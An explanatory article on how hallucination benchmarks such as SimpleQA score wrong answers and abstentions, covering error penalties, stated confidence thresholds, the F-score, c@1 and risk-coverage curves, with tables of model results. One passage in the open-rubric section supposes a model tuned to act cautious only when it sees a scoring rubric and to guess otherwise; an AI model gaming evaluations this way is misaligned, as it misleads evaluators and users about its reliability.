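Critics of error penalties object that no single value of L is right. Wei and colleagues accept that the choice is somewhat arbitrary and recommend a penalty only to people willing to set one for their own use. The ranking of the three outcomes in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules, is compatible with any penalty above 0. Deductions of 0.01 points and 99 points both satisfy it, though a model would need to be 1% sure to answer under the first and 99% sure under the second. Among the penalties in the earlier tables, the ranking excludes only L = 0, which is accuracy.

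The harm from a wrong answer can vary even for a single question. Horokh and Rizzo note that a wrong birthday may have no consequences in casual use but could be dangerous if a hospital needs the date to verify a patient's treatment. A benchmark contains only the question, so its designers cannot tell which situation the penalty should reflect. Errors also differ in size. Kalai and colleagues note that overstating the capacity on a lift's sign is worse than a small mistake in helping a student revise. A fixed penalty deducts the same amount for a date that is one day out as for one that is a century out.

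A badly chosen penalty can encourage a model to answer too often or too rarely. Suppose a model is 60% sure of an answer and an error harms the user by 3 points. A benchmark with L = 1 rewards the model for answering, with an expected gain of 0.2 points, while the user expects to lose 0.6. If an error harms the user by only a quarter of a point, a benchmark with L = 3 rewards the model for withholding an answer with an expected value to the user of 0.5 points.

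The value of L can change rankings a lot. The table gives scores for four models from 2024, recalculated from Wei and colleagues' published SimpleQA results, again in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | L = 0.25 | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 30.7 | −5.4 | −101.6 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 23.0 | −22.6 | −144.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 19.9 | −7.2 | −79.4 |
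| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 0.2 | −14.5 | −53.7 |

A quarter-point deduction leaves the models in the same order as accuracy does. At L = 1, Claude 3 Haiku overtakes GPT-4o, which answered more than seven times as many questions correctly. At L = 3, Haiku comes first because it attempted only a quarter of the questions, even though it was the least precise of the four models. About 21% of its attempted answers were correct, compared with 38% to 47% for the others. When every model's precision is below the threshold, each extra attempt tends to lower the score, so the ranking largely reflects how few questions each model attempted.

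Defenders of penalties reply that scoring by accuracy also means choosing a value for L, because it sets L at 0, which few users would pick for questions they cannot check themselves. Kalai and colleagues concede that net score's 50% threshold is not right for every use, but consider it arguably better than 0%.

Evaluators can also let readers choose the penalty by publishing the shares of right and wrong answers. If one model has more of both than another, the two tie when the penalty equals the difference in right answers divided by the difference in wrong ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie at L = 0.38, and o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tie at L = 1.15. To compare two models, a reader only has to decide whether her own penalty would be above or below the value at which they tie, which is easier than choosing an exact penalty.

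Publishing the shares helps people choose between existing models, but it gives a model no guidance during the test on how cautious to be. A model that abstains below 50% confidence will abstain too often under a small penalty and too rarely under a large one, even if it could have adapted to either. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the penalty in the question.

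## Telling the model how errors are scored

When the penalty for wrong answers appears only in the evaluator's scoring script, the model has no information about how much a wrong answer will lower its score. A low score may then mean only that the developer and the evaluator had different penalties in mind.

Kalai and colleagues call a question open-rubric if it states how the grader treats errors and abstentions, and closed-rubric if the scoring is hidden. Open-rubric questions let the evaluator test whether the model adjusts to the stakes. The proposal first appeared in a September 2025 preprint, in which OpenAI's researchers called such statements "explicit confidence targets". *Nature* published the revised paper in April 2026. The preprint credits Wu and colleagues (2025) with using prompts that state a penalty before it did. Exams have stated their penalties for much longer. India's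 JEE and NEET entrance exams, for example, deduct marks for wrong answers and give the marking scheme in the instructions.

### Wording the rule

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reprints the short instruction that Kalai and colleagues appended to each question in their experiment. At a threshold of 75%, the instruction tells the model to abstain if its answer is less than 75% likely to be correct, and that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. At a threshold of 0, it tells the model never to abstain and to make its best guess if unsure.

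This abstention-reward form of the rule is equivalent to the previous section's error penalty with L = t/(1 − t). *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a third version, which subtracts t from each reward-form score.

| Form of the rule | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Scores at t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention reward | 1 | t | 0 | 1, 0.75, 0 |
| Error penalty | 1 | 0 | −t/(1 − t) | 1, 0, −3 |
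| Third version | 1 − t | 0 | −t | 0.25, 0, −0.75 |

All three forms favour the same choice on every question, and they rank models identically at any one threshold. Their rankings can differ when an evaluator averages over several thresholds. The penalty form deducts 1 point for an error at t = 0.5 and 9 points at t = 0.9, so the strictest threshold dominates the average. In the reward form, every score lies between 0 and 1, but a model that always abstains gets 0.9 at t = 0.9, which looks excellent to anyone who doesn't know the baseline.

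The sample instruction in the preprint uses the penalty form. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. (The preprint gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but the formula gives 3.)

### One model for every threshold

OpenAI's researchers argue that one model can be best at every confidence threshold if it is told which threshold applies. Otherwise, only a model that is always right can be best at all of them.

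Suppose a model's best answers to three questions are 95%, 80% and 60% likely to be right. It should answer all three at a threshold of 50%, the first two at 75% and only the first at 90%. A model that always answers the first two loses an expected 0.2 points at the 50% threshold by skipping the third question, and an expected 1 point at the 90% threshold by answering the second. A model given the scoring rule can avoid both losses.

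The preprint calls this ability behavioural calibration. Evaluators can check for it by comparing right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking the model for a probability. The researchers also expect that stating the thresholds will make agreement easier. The values can be somewhat arbitrary, or even random, because no developer has to build a model around one of them.

### The four-model experiment

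In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether an open rubric would encourage developers to adopt a technique that reduces hallucinations. They used the consistency check from the previous section, in which the model compares two of its own answers and abstains if they disagree.

The researchers ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with default settings, first without a rubric and then with stated thresholds of 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. Each cell in the table shows the score without the check, followed by the score with it.

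| Points per 100 questions | Closed rubric, accuracy | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy under closed rubrics, but under open rubrics it raised every score at every penalty, including 3 and 9. The differences in the table are far larger than chance would explain.

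The gains at L = 0 are weaker evidence than they look. The rubric there forbids abstaining, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that asks the model to pick the better of its two answers, which a developer could also use on an ordinary accuracy test. At L = 1, the check had already raised every model's net score under a closed rubric, so the penalty alone was enough to make the check worthwhile.

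The scores without the check show the benefit of stating the rule more clearly. Compared with the closed-rubric net scores in the previous section, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 43 to 46, GPT-5 from 5 to 18, Grok 4 from 2 to 22 and Claude Opus 4.5 from 7 to 14. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, adding one instruction raised the score about as much as the check did, and the check needs three calls to the model instead of one. Claude Opus 4.5 also fell from second place to last, because its default caution had suited a penalty of 1 and it lost that advantage once the other models were told the penalty.

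All four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but without the check they did not abstain enough to avoid the negative scores mentioned earlier at penalties of 3 and 9. With no rubric, Gemini 3 Pro got 71 questions right and 28 wrong per hundred, a precision of about 72%. At L = 3, the prompt's instruction was to abstain below 75% confidence, but the model's negative score means that its precision was still under 75%. The instruction therefore raised precision by at most about three points.

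Gemini 3 Pro could have scored much higher. With the check and no rubric, it got about 61 questions right and 9 wrong per hundred, a precision of 87%, which would earn about 34 points at L = 3. Disagreement between its two answers was therefore a far better guide to when it should abstain than its judgement after reading the rule.

### GPT-5-mini and o4-mini under both rubrics

The same researchers ran the example pair with a closed rubric and with an open rubric at L = 0, which tells the model to guess.

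| Share of SimpleQA questions | GPT-5-mini, closed | GPT-5-mini, told to guess | o4-mini, closed | o4-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 21.8% | 20.6% | 20.2% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 79.3% |
| Abstained | 63.2% | 1.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

o4-mini led on accuracy because it answered more questions, and its lead disappeared once both models had to guess. Almost all of the change came from GPT-5-mini, because o4-mini had already been answering nearly everything.

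An evaluator who cares only about knowledge can keep accuracy as the metric and tell the model so. This doesn't make guessing desirable outside the test, since GPT-5-mini made nearly as many errors as o4-mini when told it would be scored on accuracy.

The rerun also tested only one direction, showing that a cautious model can start guessing on request. It did not test whether o4-mini would become cautious if the prompt stated a heavy penalty for errors, which is the ability users need when the stakes are high.

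### Do models respond to the number?

Independent tests are less encouraging than the four-model experiment. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models the penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. These penalties correspond to confidence thresholds from about 9% to 99%. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The models' abstention rate hardly changed as the penalty grew.

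GPT-5-mini, one of the ten models, gave an average confidence of 67% on Humanity's Last Exam when the penalty was 10 or more, well below the 91% needed to justify answering even at a penalty of 10. Yet its decision to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. It abstained on 63% of SimpleQA without any instruction, so its caution about obscure facts evidently did not extend to hard exam questions. Telling GPT-5-mini and the other models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

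Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low to justify answering under the penalty. This improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, so the models had not made full use of their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer. That confidence was also too high, because all ten still scored below 0, the score for abstaining on every question.

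Small changes in wording can matter more than the threshold. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test on four-option questions in which models were told to abstain, by passing the question to another model, if their confidence was below a stated level. With the original prompt, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of the 20 paraphrases tried, 13 produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%. GPT-4o abstained too often. According to Moon, it abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time.

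Moon's own experiment is the closest check on the proposal, because it uses the same rubric wording and grading template as Kalai and colleagues. Moon tested four small open models, each at three stages of training. In half of the runs, Moon added a line asking the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table gives the average abstention rate on 500 short factual questions.

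| Prompt | No rule | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

If the models followed the rule, abstention would rise, or at least not fall, from t = 0.5 to t = 0.9. Under the original wording, it fell by about five points. The added line greatly raised abstention, even when the prompt contained no scoring rule, but made it no more responsive to the threshold. Abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but in four other models where it started much lower, it also moved by at most 3.4 points.

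Averages can hide inconsistent decisions on individual questions. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should not answer the same question at 90%, unless the rule changes its confidence in its answer. With the original wording, Moon found such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the worst model. All 12 versions also scored below 0 at a threshold of 75%.

To test whether the models failed only because they could not estimate their chances of being correct, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that it was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. If that probability is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Some of them seemed to rely partly on their own estimate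 of whether the answer was correct instead of the stated probability, so the test does not fully isolate the cause. Still, poor estimates cannot be the whole explanation. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond to the threshold in this test, scoring 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention on ordinary questions barely changed with it.

Scale may partly explain the conflict with the four-model experiment. Moon's models are small, with between 3 and 32 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading commercial ones. The choice of questions is less likely to explain the small models' results, because they also failed to abstain more at a 90% threshold than at 75% on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned-up version of the test that Kalai and colleagues used. Not every open model did badly, since OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question at the 75% threshold, comfortably above the score for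 always abstaining.

Evaluators cannot tell from a high abstention rate alone whether a model follows an open rubric, so they need to ask the same questions at two or more thresholds and check which answers the model withdraws.

### From tests to ordinary questions

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely add a confidence threshold to a question, and say that closed rubrics are closer to real use. A closed test with well-chosen penalties could also measure whether the model can judge for itself how much harm an error would do. An open test cannot measure this because it states the penalty.

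A company could set the threshold for its users. OpenAI's researchers suggest putting the instruction in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. A hospital could then require its assistant to be 95% confident before answering, while a quiz app could require only 20%. This would work only if the threshold affected when the model answered.

A model that follows a stated scoring rule may stop doing so when the rest of the prompt changes. Moon trained one small model to follow stated thresholds, and at 75% it answered only 1% of questions. When Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words, it answered more than 93% of them. This result comes from one training method on one small model, but it shows that good performance with a stated rubric can depend on the exact form of the test. A developer could also produce a model that is careful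 when it sees a rubric and guesses otherwise. Evaluators would miss this unless they kept some questions without a stated rubric.

Burns (2025), in *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, objects to thresholds themselves because they treat all replies on the same side of the line alike. In one example, two models each give the right option a probability of 40%. The first spreads nearly all the rest over wrong options, while the second gives 39% to "I don't know". Burns's default score subtracts the total probability of the wrong options from that of the right one and multiplies the result by one minus the probability of "I don't know". The first model gets −0.19 and the second +0.12. The score captures a real difference in how the models are uncertain, but it requires a probability for every option, so it suits multiple-choice tests better than questions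 like SimpleQA's. A threshold rule also scores only the reply, which is all a user sees.

Kalai and colleagues describe the supporting experiment as stylised, and it covers only one technique on one set of short questions. Three of the four researchers did the work at OpenAI, which also made SimpleQA, the grading model and one of the models under test. The results don't obviously favour OpenAI, since GPT-5 came third at L = 1, and the code is public. The independent tests still matter more than usual, because they point to a weakness that appears in the original experiment only as negative scores.

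### Adoption

OpenAI's researchers want stated thresholds added to the tests on which developers already compete, such as SWE-bench. Abstaining on SWE-bench would presumably mean declining to submit a fix.

Research groups have started adding stated penalties for errors to established tests. Wang and colleagues, for example, used Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, which normally give no credit for "I don't know". These experiments show that adding penalties is technically easy, but they do not change how the benchmarks' own leaderboards rank models.

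Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for short questions. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 in total on their four-model experiment, which used five versions of every question and two answers to each. Repeating a long programming task at several thresholds would cost much more.

Developers are also training models to meet stated thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) sets out to train a single model that follows whatever threshold the user requests. An earlier attempt varied the threshold during training and included it in the prompt, but hallucination rates stayed largely the same across thresholds.

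## Combining precision and completeness in one ratio

Someone has to choose the size of an error penalty, whether or not the prompt states it. Some benchmark designers avoid that choice by combining precision and accuracy into one ratio. Under such a ratio, a model that answers almost nothing scores low, and a model that answers everything can often score higher by dropping its worst guesses. The best-known examples in question answering are SimpleQA's F-score and the older c@1.

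Precision has to be combined with a measure of completeness because a model can inflate its precision by skipping questions. Suppose a model has attempted m = C + W questions, with C right and W wrong. If it answers one more, with probability p of being right, its expected precision goes from C/m to (C + p)/(m + 1), which is an increase only if p is above C/m. Any answer less likely to be right than that lowers its expected precision, so the best policy is to answer only the easiest question. Peñas and Rodrigo (2011), in *A Simple Measure to Assess Non-response*, reject precision as a measure because it would reward a system that cheats in this way.

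The next table shows the effect for an imaginary model given 100 questions. It has a 99% chance of being right on one question, 90% on another 19, 50% on 30 and 10% on the remaining 50. The last column gives points per 100 questions under an error penalty of 3.

| Questions answered | Accuracy | Precision | F-score | c@1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the easiest | 1% | 99% | 2% | 2% | 1 |
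| The easiest 20 | 18% | 90% | 30% | 33% | 12 |
| The easiest 50 | 33% | 66% | 44% | 50% | −18 |
| All 100 | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | −148 |

Precision is highest when the model answers one question, and accuracy is highest when it answers all of them. Both combined ratios peak at 50 answers. Answering 50 is a sensible compromise if errors do little harm, but with a penalty of 3 per error, the model should stop at 20.

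### SimpleQA's F-score

The F-score comes from information retrieval, where engineers use it to combine a search engine's precision with its recall, the share of relevant documents it finds. Wei and colleagues adapted it for SimpleQA by taking the harmonic mean of accuracy and precision, which is 2 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. Accuracy is C/N and precision is C/m, so

F = 2/(N/C + m/C) = 2C/(N + m)

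A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of two numbers. The ordinary average of 99% and 1% is 50%, but their harmonic mean is about 2%, so a system can't get a high score by answering only one easy question.

The denominator of the F-score can be written as 2C + 2W + A, where C, W and A are the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A wrong answer adds 2 to the denominator and an abstention adds 1, so abstaining scores better than answering wrongly as long as the model has answered at least one question correctly.

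A model that answers every question and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. Wei and colleagues point out that a model with 80% precision needs only 19% accuracy to match that score. Out of 100 questions, the second model answers about 24 and gets 5 wrong, while the first gets 70 wrong.

The F-score also avoids the main problem with large penalties on hard tests, which is that they can rank a model above much more knowledgeable ones because it seldom answers. Claude 3 Haiku outranked three such models this way at a penalty of 3, but its F-score is 8.2%, the lowest of the eight models that Wei and colleagues tested, compared with 38.4% for GPT-4o and 44.8% for o1-preview. A model that always abstains has an F-score of 0, the lowest possible score.

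### The threshold hidden in the F-score

The F-score has no penalty to set, but it still implies a confidence threshold. Suppose a model has C correct answers from m attempts and is considering one more question, with probability p of being right. Answering raises the expected score if

2(C + p)/(N + m + 1) > 2C/(N + m)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves p(N + m) > C, or

p > C/(N + m) = F/2

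The threshold is half the model's current F-score. An F-score cannot exceed 100%, so the threshold never exceeds 50%, however harmful an error is. Substituting t = F/2 into the earlier formula L = t/(1 − t) gives the corresponding error penalty, F/(2 − F).

| F-score | Confidence threshold | Equivalent penalty L |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.33 |
| 70% | 35% | 0.54 |
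| 90% | 45% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 50% | 1 |

Below an F-score of 40%, the equivalent penalty is smaller than the quarter point the old SAT deducted for a wrong answer. Weak models therefore have the most reason to guess. In tests by Wei and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of SimpleQA right and 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong. GPT-4o-mini has the higher F-score, 8.6% against 8.2%, although it gave about 20 more wrong answers for each additional right one.

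Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved the general result for programs that sort items into classes. If a program's probabilities are accurate, the threshold that maximises its F-score is half the best F-score it can achieve. They also pointed out the odd consequence that the right decision about one item depends on all the others in the batch.

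The same thing happens on SimpleQA. Suppose a model has answered 99 of 100 questions and is 20% sure of its answer to the last. If it got a tenth of the 99 right, its threshold is about 5% and it should answer. If it got nine-tenths right, its threshold is about 45% and it should abstain, even though the last question and the harm a wrong answer would do are the same. Under an error penalty, by contrast, the threshold is the same for every question and every model.

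A model that has no way to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones maximises its expected F-score by answering every question. If it answers m of N questions and each answer has the same probability q of being right, the expected F-score is 2qm/(N + m), which rises with m even when q is 1%. Lipton and colleagues prove the equivalent for classifiers and give the example of a system that tags biomedical articles with 26,853 subject labels. If the system had no useful information about a rare label, it would maximise its F-score for that label by attaching it to every article.

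Wei and colleagues discuss this weakness in the SimpleQA paper and thank Adam Kalai for pointing it out. They show that an answer with a better than 50% chance of being right always improves the expected F-score, and object that this encourages guessing at 50% confidence. This is correct, but 50% is only the upper limit of the threshold above which guessing helps. By the derivation above, the F-scores of their eight models imply thresholds between about 4% and 22%, so the metric rewarded guesses made with much less confidence than their description suggests.

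The error penalty they suggest instead has no such limit. A penalty of 9 points sets the threshold at 90%, which is higher than the F-score's threshold can ever be. An evaluator could raise the F-score's limit by giving precision more weight. In the common weighted version with β = 0.5, the formula becomes 1.25C/(0.25N + m) and the threshold is 80% of the score, so the threshold can be at most 80%. But the evaluator then has to choose β, which is no easier to justify than a penalty.

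### c@1

Peñas and Rodrigo developed c@1 for the question-answering campaigns of the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF), in which research teams tested their systems on a shared set of questions. CLEF had used accuracy from the start, but Peñas and Rodrigo thought it gave teams no reason to build systems that check an answer before giving it. In 2001, TREC, a similar series of campaigns, let systems leave questions blank. It reported how many questions they answered and how many of those answers were right, but did not combine the two figures.

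They began with the net score, (C − W)/N. Halving it and adding one half gives C/N + 0.5 × A/N, which ranks systems in the same order. In this form, each unanswered question earns half a point, as if the system would have got half of its blanks right. Peñas and Rodrigo object that the half is arbitrary and that every system receives it, however badly it did on the questions it answered. They replace it with the system's own accuracy:

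c@1 = C/N + (C/N)(A/N) = (C/N)(1 + A/N)

A system that answers everything gets its ordinary accuracy, and one that answers nothing gets 0. Peñas and Rodrigo also considered other values for a blank. Crediting blanks at the system's precision makes the score equal to precision, so it has the loophole described above. Crediting them at the share of attempted answers that were wrong is worse, because a system could get a nearly perfect score by answering one question wrongly and skipping the rest.

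To find the threshold, suppose again that the model answers one more question. C becomes C + p on average and A becomes A − 1, so answering helps if

(C + p)(N + A − 1) > C(N + A)

which simplifies to p > C/(N + A − 1). On a long test the 1 makes almost no difference, and the threshold is roughly accuracy divided by (1 + A/N). For a model that answers everything, this is its accuracy, so it gains by withdrawing any answer that is less likely to be right than its average one. The F-score threshold for the same model would be half as high. c@1 has no 50% limit either, since a model that answers everything and gets 90% right should withdraw answers that it is only 80% sure of.

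Two systems for German in the 2009 CLEF campaign answered nearly the same number of the 500 questions correctly. One got 189 right and 311 wrong. The other got 187 right and 230 wrong and left 83 blank. The first was ahead on accuracy, 38% to 37%, but the second was well ahead on c@1, 44% to 38%. Peñas and Rodrigo also compared 44 sets of results on random samples of the questions. c@1 separated systems with 95% confidence in 58% of comparisons, against 59% for the net score and 55% for accuracy, so it distinguished systems about as well as the other two measures.

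The credit for blanks is harder to defend as an estimate of what a model would have got right. For GPT-5-mini's default run on SimpleQA, c@1 adds about 10 points for blanks (16% of 63.2), but the model gained only 5.8 points of accuracy when Kalai and colleagues told it to guess. A model that abstains well skips the questions it is worst at, so its accuracy on them should be lower than its accuracy overall. The extra points are better understood as a reward for avoiding errors, but that reward is larger for models that do well elsewhere on the test, even though the value of a blank to a user has no obvious connection with the model's other answers.

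c@1 remains in use outside CLEF. *A Survey on Legal Question Answering Systems* (2021) includes it among the field's metrics, since wrong answers about the law can confuse users and damage their trust.

### The example pair under both ratios

The table below uses the counts that OpenAI published for the two example models.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-score | 30% | 24% | 0% |
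| Threshold under the F-score | 15% | 12% | 0% |
| c@1 | 33% | 24% | 0% |
| Threshold under c@1 | 14% | 24% | 0% |

Both ratios reverse the ranking by accuracy and put gpt-5-thinking-mini first. o4-mini's scores barely differ from its accuracy because it answered almost every question.

The F-score rewards caution only slightly, though. In the later run by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5-mini gave more than three times as many wrong answers when told to guess as it did by default, but its F-score fell only from 23.4% to 22.0%. Its c@1 score fell further, from 26% to 22%.

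Whether a technique for reducing errors looks worth adopting can also depend on which ratio is used, as with the consistency check in the four-model experiment. Kalai and colleagues published accuracies and net scores from which both ratios can be calculated, with and without the check. These figures are whole percentages, so differences of about a point may be due to rounding.

| Without check → with check | F-score | c@1 | Net score |
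|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 72 | 72 → 79 | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 51 → 54 | 52 → 60 | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 50 → 48 | 51 → 54 | 2 → 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 → 44 | 49 → 50 | 7 → 14 |

The threshold explains the result for Grok 4. The check removed about 45 answers per hundred questions, and 13 of those (29%) were right. Because Grok 4's F-score threshold was 25%, removing them lowered its F-score, even though more than two-thirds were false. GPT-5's F-score rose because only about 19% of the answers it lost were right. A developer relying on the F-score would have little reason to adopt the check for three of the four models, although it raises the net score substantially for all four. Without the check, ranking the models by F-score also gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy, while ranking them by net score gives a different one.

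### SimpleQA Verified and later benchmarks

Haas and colleagues at Google kept the F-score as the main metric for SimpleQA Verified and put much of their work into choosing the questions. They first removed questions that shared a source with another, cutting the set from 4,326 to 3,095. They then removed near-duplicates and questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their pages, balanced the topics and types of answer, and resolved conflicts between sources. Finally, they dropped questions that three leading models could all answer, leaving 1,000.

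They also made grading changes that affect the F-score. A reply that lists several possible answers without settling on one was incorrect under the original instructions but now counts as not attempted, which adds less to the F-score's denominator. For many numerical questions, they replaced the exact figure with an acceptable range. The original grader had marked a reply wrong for giving 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 instead of 2,111,578. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

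The next table gives some of the results that Haas and colleagues published in September 2025.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Answer rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 55.9% | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 53.8% | 94.6% | 52.3% |
| o3 | 51.6% | 52.0% | 99.3% | 51.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 54.1% | 35.5% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27.8% | 28.7% | 96.9% | 28.2% |
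| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 42.8% | 40.4% | 24.6% |
| o4-mini | 23.0% | 23.8% | 96.5% | 23.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro led at the time, but newer models have since done better on similar questions. The 71% F-score calculated above for Gemini 3 Pro is not directly comparable because it comes from the original SimpleQA in February 2026.

Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are practically tied, but Flash gave 8.6 more right answers and 52.8 more wrong ones per hundred questions. If a right answer earns one point, treating the two as tied means deducting about 0.16 points for each wrong answer, which matches the penalty that the formula gives for an F-score of 28%. Few leaderboard readers would guess that the ranking implies this penalty.

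Other benchmarks have adopted the F-score. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) and *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024) use the same grades and rates as the original SimpleQA, but *Chinese SafetyQA* calls the F-score "accuracy", which could mislead readers who compare its results with those of other tests. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on the continual training of frontier models, scores SimpleQA Verified by F-score and describes abstention under this metric as "neither free nor fatal". *VERISCORE* (2024) applies an F-score to the individual claims in a long answer. Some studies use another F-score to judge whether a model abstains on the right questions.

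Kalai and colleagues cite Google's announcement of Gemini 3 as an example of the habit of reporting only accuracy for SimpleQA. Leaving out the F-score makes little difference for Gemini 3 Pro, which answers nearly every question and has the same accuracy and F-score to the nearest point. It matters more for Claude Opus 4.5, whose accuracy of 37% is seven points below its F-score.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own tests of models, reports accuracy for a different reason. Its *SimpleQA Verified* page (2026) explains that it departs from Google's F-score because the share of correct answers is easier to interpret. By default, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, after trying nine instructions on 12 models, Epoch AI began telling every model that wrong answers carry no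 penalty and that it should give its best guess, and it retired the earlier scores. Among the models it tested again, the average rate of declining fell from 15% to below 1%. At that level the F-score, c@1 and accuracy are almost identical, and none of them measures how readily a model would abstain without the instruction.

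## Scoring confidence instead of the decision to answer

When models are told to guess, they answer almost every question, but users still cannot tell which answers are guesses. Under confidence scoring, the model attaches a probability to every answer. The evaluator scores those probabilities and no longer has to decide how sure a model should be before it answers. An error penalty would fix one threshold for all users, but with probabilities, each user can choose their own. A clerk who copies answers into official records can discard everything below 95%, while a researcher who checks every answer can keep everything above 10%.

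Confidence figures can come from several sources. The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage. *I-CALM* also tests a figure calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, but these probabilities were available for only one of its three models, the open Llama 3 8B. A third method, used in the consistency check, is to measure agreement between repeated answers.

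### Risk–coverage curves

To draw a risk–coverage curve, an evaluator gets an answer to every question and sorts the answers from most to least confident. The evaluator keeps only the top answer, then the top two, and so on, each time calculating the share of kept answers that are wrong. This share is the selective risk, which equals one minus precision. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers the evaluator keeps.

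Suppose three models each answer five questions and get three right, for an accuracy of 60%. They differ only in which answers they are most confident about. The table lists each model's answers from most to least confident, with C for correct and W for wrong.

| Order | Risk, top 1 | Top 2 | Top 3 | Top 4 | All 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, C, C, W, W | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
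| C, C, W, C, W | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| W, W, C, C, C | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The average of the five risks is the area under the risk–coverage curve, or AURC, and lower is better. All three curves end at 0.40 because the order of the answers no longer matters at full coverage. A model whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right would average 0.40 over many tests. The last model in the table does worse because its two most confident answers are both wrong.

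*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits the risk-coverage curve to El-Yaniv and a co-author in 2010. Question-answering researchers had already used the same calculation under another name.

### TREC 2002 and Watson

In 2002 the TREC campaign stopped asking for up to five candidate answers per question. Teams had to submit exactly one response to each of 500 questions and list the responses from most to least confident. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation* (2003), explains that a wrong answer is much worse than "Don't know" in many applications, so systems must be able to recognise when they have no answer. The scoring formula was

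confidence-weighted score = (1/N) × Σ (number correct among the first i responses)/i

where i runs from 1 to N. Each term is the precision of the top i responses, so the score is one minus the AURC. The three models in the table would get 0.87, 0.80 and 0.29.

Under the new score, a system that answered 54.2% of the questions correctly finished ahead of one that answered 58.0% correctly, a difference of 19 questions, because it was better at ranking its answers by confidence. Voorhees did not list these two among the systems whose scores were too close to separate.

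The drawback is that the score depends heavily on a few answers at the top of the list. With 500 questions, a correct answer in first place adds about ten times as much to the score as one in the middle and about 3,400 times as much as one in last place. The score can therefore change noticeably if a judge changes her mind about a top-ranked answer. Voorhees had three people judge every response and found that the choice of judge affected system rankings slightly more under the confidence-weighted score than under the number of right answers. She also estimated that two systems' scores had to differ by at least 0.07 for a new set of 500 questions to reverse their order less than 5% of the time.

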